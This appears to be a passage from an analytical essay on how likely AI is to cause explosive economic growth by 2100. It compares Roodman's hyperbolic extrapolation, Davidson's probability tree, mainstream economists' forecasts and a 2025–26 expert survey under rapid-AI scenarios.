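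The age of a growth trend is a weak basis for estimating the probability of explosive growth. One rule of thumb treats the present as a random moment in the trend's life, so a trend that has lasted t years has a T ÷ (t + T) chance of ending within the next T years. For 120 years of steady growth and an 80-year forecast, that gives 80 ÷ 200, or 40%. But this counts any end to the trend, including a slowdown or a rise from 2% to 4%. If half of all breaks were upward and one in five of those reached 30% a year, the chance of explosive growth would be 4%. If only one in fifty did, it would be 0.4%. We have no good evidence for these fractions.

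In Cold Takes, Karnofsky responds to the argument that AI powerful enough to transform the economy would break a pattern of constant growth, so predictions of it this century should face a very high burden of proof. He answers that growth has sped up before, whether gradually or in a series of distinct growth modes, and he thinks either history makes a future growth explosion plausible enough to consider. His case would be a bit weaker if it rested on growth modes alone.

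This answers that objection. Two percent growth has been normal only for the last 150 years, so a forecaster can't treat it as a permanent feature of economies. But lowering the burden of proof doesn't provide evidence that AI will speed up growth. For that, Karnofsky relies on growth theory, in which sufficiently capable AI restores the feedback loop between output and ideas. He uses the historical record as extra support for the theory.

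He also says that if better data showed growth had not been accelerating, he would lose Roodman's extrapolation and probably replace it with one like Hanson's, though he admits there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern in their timing or speed. His theoretical case would survive, but he would consider the whole argument somewhat less solid.

### Blending a conventional forecast with the hyperbolic model

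Roodman doesn't take his own curve as a literal forecast, but he thinks forecasters do better when they combine an outside view with what they know about the case. He would add some of the hyperbolic model to a conventional forecast, even one of stagnation. He argued that a tiny amount is enough to raise the probability the forecast gives to extreme outcomes.

An invented example shows how this works. A forecaster gives 20% weight to a model with a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100, and 80% weight to a model with almost no chance. Her overall probability is

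20% × 50% + 80% × 0% = 10%

The second model has four times the weight but adds nothing to the probability of explosive growth. The result therefore depends only on how much weight she gives the first model and how likely that model makes an explosion:

| Weight on the accelerating model | If it gives a 50% chance | If it gives a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
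| 20% | 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 45% |

Giving explosive growth a 10% chance barely changes a forecaster's central forecast. Suppose she uses the modern trend for the other 90%, with average growth of 2% and a standard deviation of one point. Her median is then about 2.1%. She can agree with a mainstream economist about the most likely growth rate and still think explosive growth is many thousands of times more likely than he does.

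She blends the probabilities. Blending the growth rates would be misleading, because giving 20% weight to 30% growth and 80% weight to 2% growth produces an average of 7.6%, which neither model predicts.

Roodman also pointed out that his model makes the expected value of future output infinite, so a blend that gives the model any weight at all has an infinite expected value too. This is a reason to avoid using expected output here, since it would be infinite whether the forecaster gave the model a weight of 50% or one in a million. The probabilities in the table do depend on how plausible she finds the model.

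The weight is hard to choose because the method doesn't supply it, and the final probability is proportional to it. Growth since 2019 helps a little. If a forecaster had given 20% weight to Roodman's own model in 2019, with its chance of over 90%, her blended probability would have been at least 18%. The update described earlier would cut the weight to about 3% and reduce the blended probability proportionally. A hyperbolic model that starts from 3% growth would have kept nearly all its weight. So putting "some weight on the hyperbolic trend" can lead to quite different probabilities, depending on the version of the trend.

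### Davidson's probability tree

Davidson's final estimate starts with the probability that we will develop a "virtual worker" by 2080, meaning AI that can do any task a top-quality human worker could do remotely. He thinks such AI would quickly lead to the robots that explosive growth would also need. He chose 2080 because in some growth models, growth takes a few decades to reach 30% after AI can replace workers, though he expects it to take only years.

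He combined three sources to estimate the chance of a virtual worker by then:

| Source | Chance by 2080 | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's estimate of when enough computing power becomes affordable, as adjusted by Davidson | 50% | 70% | 35 points |
| A survey of AI researchers | 45% | 15% | 7 points |
| Davidson's own earlier report on when to expect human-level AI | 15% | 15% | 2 points |
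| **Total** | | | **44%, or about 45%** |

Cotra's best guess was about 70%, but Davidson deliberately stayed closer to her low estimate of 40%. Her framework still accounts for most of the total.

He then asked whether a virtual worker would cause explosive growth. He gave about 80% weight to theories in which growth ultimately comes from new ideas, and these imply explosive growth if AI can replace workers. He raised this to 90% because some other theories imply it too, then lowered it to 80% because possibly none of the theories applies to an economy that doesn't need human labour. He took off a quarter for unanticipated bottlenecks, a topic he had researched very little, which left 80% × 75% = 60%. If he had picked the number directly, he would have said about 75%.

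He also allows a 2% chance of explosive growth if no virtual worker arrives by 2080. The cause could be something unknown, or another technology such as brain emulation, which would run copies of human minds on computers. The whole calculation is

45% × 60% + 55% × 2% = 27% + 1% = 28%

which he rounds to 30%.

This is also a blend, but the weights are probabilities about AI rather than judgments about which historical series to trust. The growth record still matters, since Davidson trusts the idea-based theories partly because they explain both the long acceleration and the recent steady growth. The ignorance story affects the result much less. He finds specific theories fairly convincing, so he assigns only 2% to rises in growth that they don't explain, though he says 5–10% could also be reasonable.

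A forecaster who distrusts those theories should lower the 60%, because it depends on them, and raise the 2%, because growth may have causes she doesn't understand. With 30% and 10% instead, the tree gives 19%. The changes partly cancel out, so Davidson's total is less sensitive to trust in growth theory than it first appears.

The same tree gives probabilities for slower growth in world output per person:

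| Outcome before 2100 | Definition | Davidson's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive growth | Above 30% a year for more than ten years | about 30% |
| Significant increase | Above 5% for more than 20 years, without an explosion | about 8% |
| Exponential growth | Average between 1.5% and 5% | about 25% |
| Slower growth | Average below 1.5% | about 40% |

The figures add up to more than 100% because he rounded them. He thinks a slowdown is more likely than explosive growth because his preferred theories predict that economic growth will slow as population growth does. A tree that left out a slowdown would make the modern trend look like the only alternative to explosive growth.

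Davidson says that on another day his probability of explosive growth might be as low as 15% or as high as 60%. Fairly ordinary changes to the inputs produce that range. With a 25% chance of a virtual worker by 2080, the tree gives about 16%. With an 80% chance, and a 75% chance that the virtual worker causes explosive growth, it gives about 60%. The only result he considers robust is that explosive, exponential and slower growth each have a probability above 10%.

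He also formed these views in 2021, so a forecaster using the tree now should at least replace the 45%. That could raise the total considerably even if she kept all his views on economics.

### Keeping the modern trend as the default

Official projections and most economists start from the modern trend and depart from it only for a specific reason. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares projections in which total US output grows by 1.3% or 1.6% a year in 2045–2049. The US Congressional Budget Office already allows for a modest improvement, as it expects total factor productivity growth to rise from an average of 0.8% a year in 2025–2029 to 1.1% in the late 2040s.

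The main reason for defaulting to the 2% trend is that growth stayed near that rate through electrification and computing. Some economists add that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Davidson accepts that 30% growth would be a very large break from the trend, but he questions whether AI belongs in the same category as electricity or computers if it can replace workers almost entirely.

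This disagreement doesn't arise in several forecasts of AI's effects, because they cover AI that does only some of the work over a limited period. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise US output by 0.93–1.16% in total over ten years (roughly 0.1% a year), or by 1.40–1.56% with a large investment boom, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). He argues that most of the tasks AI could affect are either low in value or can't yet be automated reliably. Arnon (2025) used the Penn Wharton budget model to forecast that AI will raise output by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075.

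In forecasts like these, most of the growth comes from the modern trend. If output grows by 2% a year for ten years, it rises by about 22%. Adding 1.25% from AI, the midpoint of Acemoglu's range, brings the total to about 23%. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* also uses a 2% baseline in its comparison of nine forecasts, wherever a forecaster gave only the extra growth from AI. The estimate of AI's contribution is based on evidence about tasks and costs, but the 2% is an assumption.

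Acemoglu's estimate is therefore weak evidence about 2100. Davidson could accept it in full, because his tree allows growth to continue at its current rate until AI can replace workers. Acemoglu was also uncertain about the period beyond current applications. In a Clark Center poll of leading economists about AI, he wrote of "huge uncertainty" and said that the applications needed for substantial growth effects didn't exist yet.

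The question in that poll, the Clark Center's *AI and Growth*, was whether AI would lead to a "substantial increase" in the growth of income per person in the United States and Western Europe over ten years. Weighted by respondents' confidence, 46% of the US panel agreed or strongly agreed, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed. But the question didn't define "substantial". Someone who expects growth to rise from 2% to 3% could strongly agree, so the poll can't distinguish economists who expect a modest improvement from those who expect the start of a growth explosion.

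### Asking what growth would be if AI advanced quickly

Davidson objected that the economists surveyed in 2018 saw growth data only for 1900–2000 and heard nothing about AI or the longer-run acceleration of growth. He thought they might otherwise have given explosive growth a higher probability. The Forecasting Research Institute has since tested part of this objection.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the institute and its collaborators surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments), and 401 members of the US public. The survey took eight hours on average. It asked respondents to forecast average US growth in 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, first based on their own expectations and then under three scenarios for AI in 2030.

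In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and finishes years of research in days or months. A capability counts only if AI does the work as cheaply and reliably as people. Respondents also heard that regulation, social norms and other obstacles could delay adoption.

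The rapid scenario is at least as demanding as Davidson's virtual worker because it includes physical work. Economists gave it a 14% chance on average. The table shows the median forecasts for US growth in 2045–2049, in percent a year. It also includes a February 2026 survey of the separate Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which 231 experts and 55 superforecasters answered a shorter version.

| Group | Main survey, own expectations | Main survey, rapid AI | Expert panel, own expectations | Expert panel, rapid AI |
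|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| AI experts | 3.0 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Computer scientists | not surveyed | not surveyed | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

No group's median comes near 30%, even with rapid AI. For comparison, US growth averaged 4.1% a year from 1951 to 1973. The economists' median 10th and 90th percentiles for growth under rapid AI were 1% and 7%.

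These forecasts are harder for Davidson to explain than the 2018 survey. He thinks a virtual worker would probably push growth to 30% within years. If the economists agreed, their median growth forecast for the late 2040s, in a world that had such AI by 2030, should be near 30%, but it is 3.5%. Superforecasters, who have less reason to defend standard growth models, gave similar answers, although their track records come from forecasting much nearer events.

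*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* lists the reasons economists gave for their forecasts. Many pointed to the decades it took for electricity, cars and personal computers to raise productivity. Others mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and the time needed to build power plants, data centres and robot factories. Some thought rapid AI progress could reduce growth by causing social unrest or leading large numbers of people to stop working.

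The last reason doesn't fit the scenario well. People leaving work would reduce output only if AI didn't replace what they had been producing, and in the standard models behind Davidson's 60%, AI does replace it. The argument about slow adoption is stronger, but it explains a delay better than it explains growth of 3.5% two decades after AI has become cheaper or better than people at most tasks. Some respondents may not have taken the scenario literally.

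Some respondents did expect much faster growth. In the main survey, a quarter of the AI experts gave a central forecast of 10% growth or more for 2045–2049 under rapid AI, and a quarter gave a 90th percentile of about 16% or more. Their optimism may reflect better knowledge of AI, enthusiasm for their own field, or both. Respondents with the highest forecasts for 2030 mostly expected AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh demographic and political obstacles.

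The survey has other limits. Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts invited completed it, although the researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region. It covers US output, so it leaves out catch-up growth in poorer countries. Because its forecasts end in 2049, it can't show what economists think about the second half of the century, which accounts for much of the chance of an explosion in Davidson's own growth model.

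The researchers also broke down the variance in the experts' forecasts for 2045–2049. Differences between the rapid scenario and the slower ones accounted for only about 5% of it. About 26% came from experts disagreeing about growth within the same scenario, and the remaining 69% or so came from each expert's own uncertainty. Knowing how quickly AI will advance by 2030 would therefore reduce these experts' uncertainty about growth only slightly. In terms of Davidson's tree, they disagree with him much more about the 60% than about the 45%.

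The probability of explosive growth depends heavily on how likely rapid AI is to cause it. If an economist kept her 14% chance of rapid AI by 2030 but accepted Davidson's 60% chance that such AI would cause explosive growth, that scenario alone would give her about an 8% chance of explosive growth. With a 5% chance instead of 60%, the figure would be 0.7%.

Erdil and Besiroglu are much closer to Davidson. They think explosive growth by 2100 is about as likely as not if AI can broadly replace human labour, and they rely on growth theory more than on any historical trend. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, went further in a 2025 model that produces growth of about 30% a year. In that model, the best amount to invest in AI computing in 2025 was about $25 trillion.

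Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together invested only about $448 billion in 2025, less than a fiftieth of that amount. Investors may be too cautious, may be unable to build so quickly, or may not expect to keep enough of the profits. But the gap is also some evidence that people with a great deal of money at stake don't expect growth to follow the model. A historical growth series can't provide this kind of evidence.
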